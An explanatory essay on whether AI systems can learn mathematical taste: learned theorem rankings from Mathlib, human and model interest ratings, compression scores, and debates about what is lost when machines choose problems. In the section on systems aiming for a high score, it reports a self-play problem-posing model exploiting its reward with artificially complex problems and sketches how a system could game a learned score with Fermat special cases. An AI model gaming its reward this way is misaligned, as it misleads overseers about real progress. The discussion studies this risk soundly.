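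With critic agents, human judgment enters mainly through the language model's training data. That data includes thousands of pages about primes and very few about numbers with 17 divisors, so the model favors primes even though nobody wrote a rule that favors them. Its verdicts therefore reflect what mathematicians have chosen to write about, including their fashions and blind spots.

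## Learning what mathematicians value from what they single out

Researchers can deliberately collect evidence of mathematicians' preferences, which a language model's training data records only by accident. Mathematicians state some results in a paper's introduction and leave others in the middle, name a few theorems, and cite some results much more than others. A program can learn from these choices and then rank theorems that nobody has commented on. Unlike a curated list, the learned ranking would also apply to statements that a system generated itself.

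Gangloff tried this on Mathlib, the main mathematics library for Lean. Many people contribute to it, and Lean has checked the proof of every theorem. Excluding automatically generated material, it contains 237,115 theorems, most of which are minor steps toward other results.

### What people marked, listed and named

Gangloff used three records of what people had singled out:

- **Marked:** the contributors who wrote a file put the theorem among the main results at the top of it. There are 3,205 such theorems.
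- **Listed:** the theorem is on at least one of four lists that people maintain alongside Mathlib, such as a list of 100 famous theorems and one of undergraduate topics.
- **Named:** the theorem's description gives it a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. There are 1,684 of these.

The three records overlap very little, so they are not just three copies of the same choice.

Gangloff then measured 15 features of each theorem that are available as soon as it has a proof. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of assumptions, and how predictable its text is to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement and its dependency height, the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. Another feature measures how evenly the results that the proof uses are spread across subfields.

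Each measurement becomes a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so an algebra theorem competes only with other algebra theorems. The score is a weighted sum of the percentiles:

score = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*φ*₁₅

where each *φ* is a feature and each *w* is its weight. Suppose there were only two features, with a weight of 2 for dependency height and −1 for similarity to earlier results. A theorem at the 90th percentile for height and the 40th for similarity would score 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.4. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate the singled-out theorems from the rest. Gangloff tested the weights on files that had played no part in choosing them.

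The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen singled-out theorem above a randomly chosen other theorem from the same subfield. An AUROC of 0.78 means that the singled-out theorem ranks higher in 78% of such pairs. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

| Ranking by | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
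| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| A language model that sees only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The 15 features together did better than any single feature. The first row is the criterion Patel and colleagues use to choose conjectures. It is clearly informative but far from sufficient. Gangloff also tested how hard a theorem is for an automated prover, which is close to the idea that a conjecture should be barely provable. On a sample of about 8,500 theorems, difficulty alone reached only 0.53 to 0.56.

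Even 0.783 would make a weak filter, because on average about 22% of the unmarked theorems in a subfield rank above a marked one. In a subfield with 10,000 unmarked theorems, a reader going down the ranking would pass about 2,200 of them before reaching a typical marked one.

The most surprising result came when Gangloff added measures of how much other proofs use a theorem, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.003. The most heavily used results in a library are often small technical facts that nobody would put in an introduction, so a theorem can be used a lot without being important. A system that has to judge a theorem before anyone has used it therefore loses little by not having these measures.

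### What the language model adds

The language model in the table, Qwen2.5-32B, rated each theorem from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). Gangloff hid the theorems' names from it. On a subset of about 24,000 theorems, he also showed it the proofs. With the proofs, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better by 0.045 on listed ones. Adding the features to its ratings still improved the results by 0.014 to 0.041, so the two methods detect partly different things.

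Gangloff attributes the model's lead on listed theorems to what it learned about the canon, the results that a mathematical community teaches, surveys and lists as landmarks. For example, features that reward long proofs would tend to undervalue Cantor's theorem about sets and their subsets, which has a short proof, but a model trained on textbooks has been exposed to the attention it gets.

A simpler explanation would be that the model recognizes famous statements. Gangloff argues against this, noting that the model's lead was about the same on the undergraduate list as on the lists of famous theorems, and that the model did slightly worse than the features on named results. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since nobody has tested a similar model without knowledge of the canon.

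The canon can't help much with a theorem that nobody has seen before. The model's performance didn't depend on having seen a particular paper. Gangloff tested it on 1,418 papers posted after its release, asking it which results their introductions stated. It scored 0.702, compared with 0.674 on older papers from the same fields.

### How much of the taste is shared

Bloom, Litt and Romik disagreed about which problems on Epoch's list were interesting, so each group might need its own ranking. Gangloff tested this by fitting one set of weights to all three records and comparing it with weights fitted to each record separately.

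For marked theorems, the common weights reached 0.758 and the separate weights 0.783. A coin toss gets 0.5, so the share of the useful signal that the common weights keep is

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283 ≈ 91%

The shares are 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named theorems. The common weights favor proofs that are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results, and draw on several subfields.

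These percentages cover only the part of taste that the 15 features can express, so reading them as shares of taste in general exaggerates agreement. Suppose curators love theorems with surprising conclusions and contributors don't care about surprise. If no feature measures surprise, neither set of weights reflects the disagreement, and the share stays close to 100%.

Tastes did not seem to differ between subfields. Weights fitted to one subfield predicted the choices made in it slightly worse than weights fitted to all of them, presumably because they were fitted to less data. The same was roughly true of about 30 categories of research papers.

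Individual mathematicians did differ in taste. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, split each one's papers into two halves, and measured how the author's choices in each half departed from the common weights. The departures in an author's two halves correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves by different authors. However, knowing an author's taste improved predictions for their other papers by only 0.008. This small effect is compatible with the disagreements on Epoch's board, because the authors were choosing which of their own finished results to present first, and people may agree on that much more than on which open problems deserve years of work.

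The common weights also partly worked in other libraries. In Metamath, a separate collection of formal proofs with its own community, Mathlib's weights predicted which theorems were on the list of 100 famous ones almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 compared with 0.778). But on theorems with names such as "commutative law", they scored only 0.416, worse than chance. The commutative law *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* is one of the most important facts about addition, but it lacks the depth that the weights reward.

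### Definitions, close variants and ordinary papers

The method works much less well for definitions. People had marked 2,735 of Mathlib's 43,306 definitions as main definitions. Features available in advance predicted these choices with an AUROC of only 0.609, compared with 0.549 for the language model and 0.677 for later use. The weights that Gangloff had learned from theorems were nearly useless for definitions.

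Gangloff studied 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and found that a definition's form adds nothing to a prediction of its use two years later once you know how much people were already using it in July 2024. A system that had just invented something like Kummer's ideal numbers would have little basis for predicting their use until somebody tried to prove theorems with them.

Choosing among close variants of a theorem is also hard. For 1,467 singled-out theorems, a language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variations. Gangloff kept only the variants that an automated prover could prove, so every candidate was true. With all the features, the score ranked the original theorem above its variants in 55% of the groups, compared with 21% for random guessing.

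Most of that success came from features that leaked the answer. They measured how predictable a statement was from the text before it in the file, which people write to lead up to the theorem they chose. For example, a paragraph that introduces right triangles makes the Pythagorean theorem easy to guess. Without those features, the success rate fell to 33%. The language model's rate was 34%.

Gangloff then tested whether the remaining success reflected a general preference for the original theorems, which people had chosen, over their variants. The test left one kind of variant at a time out of the fitting, removed both the leaked context and the counts of a statement's arguments, and compared the originals with the omitted variants. The score ranked the original above 55% of the weaker versions and 56% of the generalizations, which is close to chance, but above only 16% of the special cases.

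Ordinary research papers are a harder test than Mathlib because their proofs leave many steps and dependencies unstated. Gangloff tried to predict which results from about 20,000 papers, dated 2010 to 2018, appeared in the papers' introductions. The statement features scored only 0.529, the proof features 0.626 and the language model 0.669. The comparison is also stricter because it compares a paper's main theorem with its other theorems and propositions rather than with every small lemma in a subfield.

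Later citations were also difficult to predict. In 4,244 papers, the features and the language model together scored 0.601 at predicting which results later authors would cite by number. Predictions based on the original authors' choices, namely which results they put in the introduction and whether they called each one a theorem or a lemma, scored 0.625. The features were much better at predicting which theorems would join Mathlib's lists, scoring 0.80 to 0.85, but most of those additions were classical results that mathematicians had valued for decades.

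There are also reasons to be cautious about the whole study. It is a preprint from November 2026 by one author, who used AI tools to write much of the code and draft parts of the text. Mathlib consists mainly of undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, so it is a poor sample of mathematical research. The finding that simple features can match a language model may already be out of date, because the language models were from 2024 and stronger ones may do better.

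A label can also reflect something other than value. A well-known author's theorem may get cited more than an equally good one by someone obscure, and a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach. Gangloff responds that these distortions affect different records, so a pattern that appears in all three records probably doesn't come from any single distortion.

### Asking people for ratings

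Researchers can avoid some of these distortions by asking people directly. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, recruited 63 people with college mathematics experience through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each participant thought about ten problems for at least a minute each and rated how interesting and difficult they were from 0 to 100. The problems came from American high school contests or were hand-written variations on them. The researchers added an extra item, "What is 28 + 13?", to identify careless raters. They also asked 12 language models for the same ratings, collecting 20 answers from each model at each setting they tried.

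The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two random groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people did. These percentages are rough because there were only 18 problems, and a few easy cases such as 28 + 13 could have raised the percentages if the calculation included those cases.

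A model can match the average human rating without matching the distribution of ratings. If half the raters give a problem 20 and half give it 80, a model that always answers 50 matches their average but no individual rater's score. The researchers therefore also measured how far, on average, a model's individual ratings would have to move to reproduce the distribution of human ones. This distance was 9.5 points between one human group and another, and ranged from 12.4 to 21.9 points for the models.

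Pooling models helped. The best combination, three Mistral models together with OpenAI's o3, had a distance of 9.07. The researchers got almost the same result when they chose a combination using some problems and tested it on others. This check matters because there are 4,083 ways to combine two or more of the 12 models, and one would expect some of them to look good by luck. The result is more encouraging about using several critics than Litt's remark about similar models, at least if developers include models with different tastes.

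The models' ratings of interest and difficulty were also closely related. For most models, one rating accounted for over 80% of the variation in the other, compared with 47% for a typical person. Averaging may explain part of the gap, because it reduces noise across a model's repeated answers that remains in one person's ratings. Still, a system that used such a model to rate how interesting problems are might mostly search for hard ones.

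Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 participants at the 2024 IMO about past IMO problems. Participants most often found a problem interesting because its statement was simple and elegant, its solution used no sophisticated techniques, or its solution was elegant. They varied widely in how much importance they gave each reason, but most models gave nearly the same answer every time.

Geometry experts gave a longer list of reasons in a 2026 survey by Quaresma and Graziani. According to Gangloff's summary, they found theorems interesting for their simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. Gangloff's features cover depth fairly well but have no good measure of surprise. They do measure how unlikely a statement's wording is according to a language model, but a trivial statement can score high on this and a theorem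 that surprises geometers can score low. The common weights mostly count unlikely wording against a theorem.

An earlier paper, *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024), gives a theoretical reason for such surveys. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program that produces theorems, whether the program will produce interesting ones. This resembles the result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof doesn't rule out ranking particular theorems reasonably well.

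People can also rate problems that models write. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 contest-style problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and showed some of the rest to 30 new participants without revealing the problems' source. The average ratings were about 59 to 63 out of 100, with no significant difference between the models. The highest-rated problem, at 82.6, was to count the four-digit numbers whose digits in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions.

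Models can write contest problems that people enjoy, at least after somebody removes the broken ones. But ratings given after a minute's thought are weak evidence of quality. Another favorite, rated 75.3, gives two equations for each of *d* and *i* and asks for the remainder when *d* is divided by *i*. Solving the equations as the paper prints them gives *i* = 3 and *d* = 11.4, so there is no ordinary remainder.

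### Specified value from an inherited source

A learned ranking counts as specified value, because designers can put the score directly into a system's objective. But the ranking still depends on people's choices, as two thought experiments show.

Suppose we replace Mathlib with the 810,000 products of three-digit numbers. If the percentiles are still calculated from Mathlib, the products score badly because their proofs are shallow and draw on very little. But if we recalculate the percentiles within the new collection, 8,100 products will be in the top 1% for any feature on which they differ, and some multiplication facts will score highly. The score can therefore show that a collection is worthless only if the percentiles come from a collection that people built.

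The second is to keep Mathlib and all the features but assign the labels at random. The method would still produce weights, but they would predict nothing. All the information about value in the score comes from the people who marked, listed and named theorems.

A learned ranking therefore applies human judgments more widely. A curator's choice of a problem gives value to that problem's solution, whereas 3,205 marked theorems can affect the score of a theorem that no human has seen. The reasons for the choices are lost, because the labels record only that somebody singled out a theorem.

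Human mathematicians also acquire their taste largely from teachers and books, so inheriting taste isn't a defect in itself. But a mathematician who learns to admire long proofs can later notice that a particular long proof is only tedious arithmetic. The fitted weights will keep giving that proof a high score until somebody supplies new labels or features.

### When a system aims for a high score

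So far the score has only described mathematics that people produced for their own reasons. A system that tries to raise its score will look for theorems that people had no reason to write down, and the score may be wrong for those theorems.

A system could game the score with special cases of Fermat's Last Theorem, such as the statement that *x*¹⁰¹ + *y*¹⁰¹ = *z*¹⁰¹ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. This case follows from the full theorem in one step, so its dependency height is one greater. Its short proof lowers the ratio of proof to statement, but the system could fix that by copying in the entire proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It could then do the same for exponents 103, 107 and so on. Mathlib's contributors don't fill the library with such statements, so fitting the weights never required giving them low scores. Gangloff's test with variants suggests that this is a real danger,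 since special cases there usually scored higher than the originals.

Honest scoring errors can also mislead a system that selects theorems by score. Suppose a theorem's score is the sum of its true value and a random error, with equal variance. If a system generates 1,000 theorems and keeps the one with the highest score, on average half of its lead over the average theorem comes from value and half from error. This is still much better than picking at random. But if the system learns which kinds of theorems get scores that are too high, it can produce more of them, and the scores will keep rising without any gain in value.

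The ratings from Mishra and colleagues show how a judge can become less reliable on new material. On model-written problems, the best judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.336 with people's, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. The models that agreed most with people about human-written problems did not reliably agree more with them about model-written ones. The sample was small, but the result is relevant to conjecture generators, which would need a judge for model-written material.

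Training runs have already gone wrong in a similar way. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), including Dong and Ma, who built STP, study systems like STP. In these systems, one model poses problems for another to solve. Over long runs, the problem-posing model learned to exploit its reward and produced artificially complex problems that no longer helped the solver. Chen and Li (2026) describe the same tendency in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* and propose making the generated theorems more diverse.

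Bailey and colleagues instead added a language model as a guide. It scores each new problem for how clean and natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems the solver hasn't yet solved. With this change, a model with 7 billion parameters eventually solved more problems than one with 671 billion that got four attempts at each. A learned measure of naturalness can therefore be useful as a reward. But the guide also had fixed targets, and the researchers measured success by problems solved, so we can't infer from this result how well such a guide would work without targets.

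Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, went further and used a learned ranking as a training goal. They trained a model to predict, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. Their best version was right for 89.7% of the mathematics pairs. They then used a smaller version to reward a second model for proposing research ideas, mostly by choosing the better of two proposals. The second model's ideas after training beat its earlier ones in 81.5% of comparisons.

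Three other language models judged those comparisons. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the new ideas still won 73% of the time, so most of the improvement over an even split didn't require citation data. Perhaps training with any language model as the judge leads a model to write proposals that other language models prefer.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the ideas, and suggest trying some of them. For mathematics, an easier first test would be to mix a system's highest-scoring theorems with main results from new papers and ask mathematicians which ones they would want to read about, without telling them the source of each.

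## What is lost when a system chooses its own problems

A ranking learned from Mathlib or from citations still depends on choices that people made. Some researchers hope that a system could eventually judge mathematics without such records. According to this argument, people would lose something:

1. To choose a problem, a system has to rank statements by how much they are worth pursuing.
2. Correctness provides no such ranking.
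3. The rankings that people use come from a community with purposes.
4. So a system without the community's lists needs another source for its ranking, and people lose something unless that source is equally good.

A system that derives every consequence of the axioms in turn is still ranking them in effect, because with limited time it will reach only some, and the order determines which. This is true even if nobody thought about worth when choosing the order. Early AI researchers called this approach the British Museum algorithm, and Gangloff notes that it yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, use what they call a silly example to show how fast the consequences multiply. If a system starts with 10 true statements and at each step uses "and" to join every pair from the step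 before, it has roughly 100 statements after one step, 10,000 after two and 10¹⁶ after four.

The second premise is true of a proof checker's verdict, but a ranking could take into account a checked proof's length, the definitions it uses and the earlier results it depends on.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which can mean either that our judgments of mathematical value come from a community with purposes or that those purposes are what make some results valuable. Our beliefs about chemistry also come from a community with purposes, but the mass of an electron doesn't depend on them. On the first reading, mathematicians could likewise have been detecting something in the mathematics itself, and a machine might learn to detect it too. On the second, there would be no value for a machine to detect if it ignored the community's purposes.

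### Value in the mathematics itself

The number theorist G. H. Hardy thought that a serious theorem connects significant ideas. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), he looks for generality and depth in such ideas. One of his examples of a theorem that lacks both is that 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089) are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals, apart from trivial cases such as 1221. Hardy considered this suitable for a puzzle column because it doesn't lead to other mathematics. To explain depth, he pictured mathematical ideas in layers, each connected to the layers above and below, but he admitted that the notion was elusive.

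Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, try to measure something similar. They argue that the mathematics people value is the part that definitions can compress. Their simplest example is how we write numbers. Without a symbol for ten or a hundred, writing 300 would take 300 strokes, but a few extra symbols shorten it to three digits. They prove that, in a simple model where the order of symbols doesn't matter, a sparse set of abbreviations shortens expressions enormously. In a model where order matters, a set of abbreviations that grows only moderately with length hardly helps.

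They then measured Mathlib. With each additional layer of definitions, a typical entry roughly doubles in length when fully expanded into basic terms, but its written length stays about the same. The longest expansion would have about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. This pattern resembles the model in which abbreviations work well.

By contrast, large parts of formal mathematics probably can't be compressed much. For example, a long list of conditions on 100 statements, each either true or false, may have no assignment that meets them all. That fact is a theorem, but for a typical list of this kind, experts believe that every proof is extremely long, whatever definitions it uses, because it essentially has to go through the 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments.

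Aksenov and colleagues turn compression into a score that they call taste:

taste = length with all definitions expanded / length as written

A system could use this score to stay in regions where definitions save a lot of work, but the 810,000 products of three-digit numbers would also score well. Writing 317 × 291 = 92,247 in strokes takes 92,857 symbols, including the multiplication and equals signs. In ordinary notation it takes 13, not counting the comma, so its ratio is over 7,000. Ordinary notation is very useful, but most of the facts you can write in it are worthless.

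Their second score, interest, is the length of a proof divided by the length of its statement, much like the criterion of Patel and colleagues. They acknowledge that a system can game it. For example, a theorem can state that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols. This statement can be short even when *k* is enormous, but the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that a proof within the system needs at least on the order of √*k* symbols, which is around 10⁵⁰ when *k* is 10¹⁰⁰. There is one such theorem for every *k*, and hardly anyone is interested in them individually.

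Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, also want a training objective that needs no human ratings of interestingness. They point out that a theorem's usefulness depends on which theorems are already known. Suppose the same 30-line argument appears in 20 proofs. Proving it once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time replaces 600 lines with 50. If an earlier lemma had already cut the argument to three lines, the new lemma would only replace 60 lines with 23.

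On this structural view, a system without human lists loses a guide to mathematics but can still explore it. Bengio and Malkin's advice fits this view. They think it is probably a good idea to train a system first on theorems that people find interesting, but mainly because it would learn more efficiently.

The Mathlib measurements are weaker support for this view than they first appear, because people wrote the library and define terms partly to keep their writing short. Aksenov and colleagues didn't measure a library of worthless theorems for comparison, and they say that a systematic comparison with human judgments of interest remains to be done. Barkeshli and colleagues, including the Fields medalist Michael Freedman, who also worked with Aksenov, don't assume that the course of mathematics was inevitable. They compare it to evolution, where natural laws constrain what can happen but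 accidents affect what does. They require an autonomous discovery system to select a few of its results as discoveries and contribute reasons for the selection. They also require independent validation, including evaluation by people.

### Value in a community's practice

A second view is that a result gets its value from what a community is trying to do. Gowers's essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000) distinguishes theory-builders from problem-solvers to describe how much mathematicians differ in this respect. The philosopher David Corfield introduced the essay to readers of a group blog because he had noticed that Tao's blog showed a different aesthetic from the one those readers mostly admired. Like Gowers, Corfield urges care with these labels (*The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, 2007).

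In a passage quoted on MacTutor's *Timothy Gowers*, Gowers describes a danger in fields such as algebraic number theory, where progress often comes from combining many existing results. Unless a problem is very famous, someone who works on it alone for years may solve it when others no longer think it matters. A system that poses its own problems faces a greater danger, because nobody else may ever have thought those problems mattered.

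In his essay, Gowers also defends combinatorics against the impression that it is just a collection of unrelated problems. He argues that its important ideas are usually general principles, which people rarely state as precise theorems. If he is right, a system that scores theorems one at a time will miss some of the principles that connect a subject's results.

Tao's essay lists many meanings of good mathematics and partly argues for this second view. But most of it follows a single story that supports the opposite view. In 1936, Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that every set of whole numbers with positive density contains evenly spaced sequences of any length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Szemerédi proved this in 1975. Others found new proofs using very different methods, and this work eventually helped Tao and Ben Green prove that the primes contain such sequences too. Tao observes that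 mathematics that is good in one sense often leads to mathematics that is good in others, and suggests that there may be a universal notion of quality.

Gowers says in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a July 2026 post, that two mathematicians can judge the significance of a result very differently without either being clearly wrong.

Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, suggests that we tend to call an object a "counterexample" when it disproves something we had good reason to believe. In August 2026, OpenAI announced the first group that is not sofic, which roughly means that finite permutations can't approximate it. Gowers doubts that many experts had strongly believed that all groups were sofic, so he would rather call it an example. The unit distance construction was a counterexample in Gowers's sense, because mathematicians had believed Erdős's conjecture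 for decades. A system that works alone could find the same object, but the discovery would not overturn anyone's beliefs.

On this community view, a system that chooses its own problems loses more than guidance about which problems matter. Its results have no communal value until mathematicians take them up. Mathematicians may well do so, as Fan Chung did when she proved a conjecture made by the program Graffiti. But Gowers doubts that a technology company could use its money to persuade mathematicians that uninteresting research was important.

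### Value in scientific use

Scientists often value mathematics for what it lets them model, compute or predict. Bengio and Malkin mention theorems that guarantee how long an algorithm will take to run. If this is the only value that counts, we lose little when a system ignores lists made by pure mathematicians. But a system that chose all its own problems would also miss the questions that scientists and engineers bring from their own work, which are the important ones by that standard.

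Expected usefulness is a poor guide to a problem's value. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory, and he didn't expect anyone to find one for many years. Much of modern encryption relies on it. A system that ranked problems by their practical use would have ignored prime numbers for most of the 2,000 years that people have studied them.

### Problems that help with other problems

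The best reply to the argument that something is lost is that a system can judge a problem by whether its solution helps with other problems. It could learn this from proofs, without asking anyone.

Aksenov and colleagues propose a version of this based on PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. It models a reader wandering through a library of theorems. The reader usually moves from a theorem to a result used in its proof, but sometimes jumps to another theorem, favoring those with high compression scores. A theorem's rank is the share of time the reader spends on it. A lemma with a short proof can therefore rank highly if theorems the reader visits often depend on it.

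But usefulness has to come from somewhere. Suppose one lemma supports 10 theorems about primes, and another supports 1,000 computer-generated theorems about numbers with 17 divisors. Each theorem refers only to its own lemma. If the reader follows references 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to any result with equal probability, they spend about 90 times as long on the lemma about 17 divisors. If the reader jumps only to theorems that people care about, and people care only about the ones on primes, the reader never visits that lemma. References pass value from one result to another, but the jumps determine where the value comes from. For Aksenov and colleagues, it comes from compression, which brings back the products and the theorems about 0 = 1.

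One could instead require a result to help in several branches of mathematics. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes a good framework as one that keeps turning up naturally across mathematics. This requirement would rule out the lemma about 17 divisors, but people also decided what counts as a separate branch. Gangloff's subfields, for example, are the folders in which Mathlib's contributors put their files.

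A system that chooses its own problems would still need much less from people. Kummer developed a large theory while working on one problem that Hilbert thought looked unimportant, so a system might develop a lot of mathematics from a short list. It would need some problems that were worth solving for another reason, but perhaps not thousands.

### A system that stops at 1900

If a system were trained on everything mathematicians had singled out by 1900 and could prove theorems as well as today's best models, it would have to decide whether to develop category theory, which Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced in 1945.

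Category theory describes mathematical objects by the arrows between them and ignores what the objects are made of. For example, an arrow from one whole number to another can mean that the first divides the second. The numbers with arrows to both 12 and 18 are then 1, 2, 3 and 6, and each of these also has an arrow to 6, the greatest common divisor. If an arrow from one set to another means that the second contains the first, the sets with arrows to both *A* and *B* are their common subsets, and each has an arrow to the overlap of *A* and *B*. If an arrow between statements means that the first implies the second, the statement "*A* and *B*" plays the same role.

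One definition therefore covers greatest common divisors, overlaps of sets and the word "and". A proof about the general definition applies to all three. For instance, the greatest common divisor of three numbers doesn't depend on which two you combine first, and neither does the overlap of three sets.

The system knew all these facts in 1900, but compression might not have recommended the new theory. Suppose that a direct proof takes 3 lines, that the general definitions take 20 lines, and that it takes another 3 lines to check that an area fits them. For *n* areas and *t* theorems, the two approaches take

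direct proofs: 3*nt* lines
general theory: 20 + 3*t* + 3*n* lines

In an invented example, proving one theorem directly in each of three areas takes 9 lines, while the theory takes 32. With ten theorems in each of ten areas, direct proofs take 300 lines and the theory takes 80. A system might therefore reject a theory before there are enough theorems for it to simplify.

The system could learn from earlier successes. By 1900, mathematicians had defined abstract groups, and Felix Klein had used groups to organize different kinds of geometry. The system might conclude that general definitions are sometimes useful and try this one. Gangloff suggests that an exploring agent could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use, because its future usefulness is hard to predict from its form. But the system would also have to try a great many other definitions, most of which would produce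 nothing useful.

Judging a theory by how much it helps with known problems would probably not have been enough either. Eilenberg and Mac Lane developed category theory for algebraic topology, which distinguishes shapes by attaching numbers or algebraic objects to them. Poincaré had laid the foundations of algebraic topology in 1895, but decades passed before mathematicians systematically treated most of these attachments as groups. The problems for which category theory was most useful hardly existed in 1900. Scientists had no use for it at the time either, and no community was asking for it.

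This test doesn't show that people choose better, because it uses a theory that we already know succeeded. The record up to 1900 also includes a huge amount of classical invariant theory, whose long calculations soon went out of fashion. A good system would have to pass over some kinds of work that were prominent in its training data. It might also develop a different theory that served the same purpose as category theory, or a better one, and people in 1900 might not have recognized its worth.

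### Failed attempts, audiences and independent posers

One loss, whichever view of value is right, is the record of failed attempts. Gangloff notes that a conjecture often attracts attention only after it has resisted proof for years. According to Gowers, mathematicians who keep failing to prove a statement may also stop seeing any reason why it should hold, even if nobody can find a counterexample.

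A system could make its own record by attempting each problem thousands of times, but its repeated failures would be weaker evidence of difficulty than failures by many different mathematicians. Suppose 20 mathematicians each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem that is within reach. They will all fail only about 12% of the time, so 20 failures suggest that the problem is hard. If 20 copies of one model share a blind spot, their 20 failures are little more evidence than one. Human records are imperfect too, as Astra's short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture showed.

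Another loss is the kind of audience that was waiting for the unit distance result. Few people would be ready for the answer to a question a machine had only just posed. Gowers imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but he thinks it would take decades to revive the tradition. He fears that AI could have a similar effect by removing people's motivation to become experts, and Alon has already stopped working on Erdős problems.

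Daniel Litt is more optimistic. In an essay summarized by Understanding AI, he imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be unbelievably excited and would start by asking about their own favorite problems. Kirwin Hampshire, another mathematician, uses a similar library to argue the opposite, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He compares mathematicians to authors in a library that already holds every possible masterpiece, and asks why anyone would make them keep writing. Litt shows that people could stay interested when machines have all the answers, but the readers in his library still choose the questions. He doesn't show that they would stay interested if machines chose those too.

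The third loss is variety among the people who pose problems. Erdős, Hilbert and Green chose different questions partly because they knew and liked different things. If most new problems came from a few similar models, topics missing from those models' problems might go unstudied. Gangloff found that individual authors' tastes differ only slightly, so the loss might usually be small. But he measured how authors ranked results they had already proved, and an unusual person may matter most for asking a question that nobody else would have asked.

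### The bias of human lists

Human lists also have gaps. Bloom called his selection of 68 conjectures personal, and it leans toward topics he likes. None of Hilbert's 23 problems comes from algebraic topology, which Poincaré had just founded and which became a central subject of the next century. Curators can only list problems they have heard of, and they are more likely to hear about problems from famous people and well-connected fields. These examples don't show how large the overall bias is.

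A system that chose its own problems could work on the many subjects that have no famous advocate. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that people will always have directions left to explore, because the possibilities multiply so fast and AI systems have limited computing power.

But a machine's choices can be biased as well. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that people may start to prioritize questions because they suit automation rather than because experts think they are significant. Gowers agrees that this could become a problem but thinks mathematicians have a lot of power to prevent it. He says that when they tell a company its system can do one thing but not another, the company tends to take that as a challenge.

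His account of what models do well suggests how their choice of problems might be biased. In August 2026, he guessed that models had an advantage on problems where you can try many ideas, not necessarily very new ones, until one works, while people were still better at conceptual arguments that come from studying a problem more deeply. A system that preferred problems it could make progress on would then pose more of the first kind. Solving those could fill real gaps in the literature, but it would be a poor way to arrive at something like category theory.

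### Could the losses be temporary?

In May 2026, Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI hadn't done anything interesting in category theory. François Charton of the AI company Axiom Math said that building theories was "completely out of reach right now" and expected breakthroughs to depend on mathematicians for some time. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal that July, likewise expects people to develop new theories while AI handles technical details.

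Tsimerman doubts that this division of labor will last. He points out that people once said AI would never do mathematics at all, and later that it would never get beyond contest problems. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks the evidence so far doesn't show whether AI's originality has a ceiling.

Gowers expects AI to eventually become better than people at solving problems, and probably also at posing them, building theories and formulating definitions. He thinks this might happen within two or three years but could take quite a bit longer. If AI did pose better problems than people, that would answer much of the argument that something is lost when a system chooses its own, because the system would have another good basis for ranking them, whether in the structure of mathematics or in what it had learned from people.

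Gowers suggests that future mathematicians might select the best of a vast amount of AI-generated mathematics and write books about it, but he sees no clear reason why AI couldn't do that too. It might learn your tastes and write the ideal textbook for you. Everyone could then have excellent mathematics to read, but people would have fewer problems in common, and Gowers thinks they would miss the pleasure of discussing mathematics with one another.
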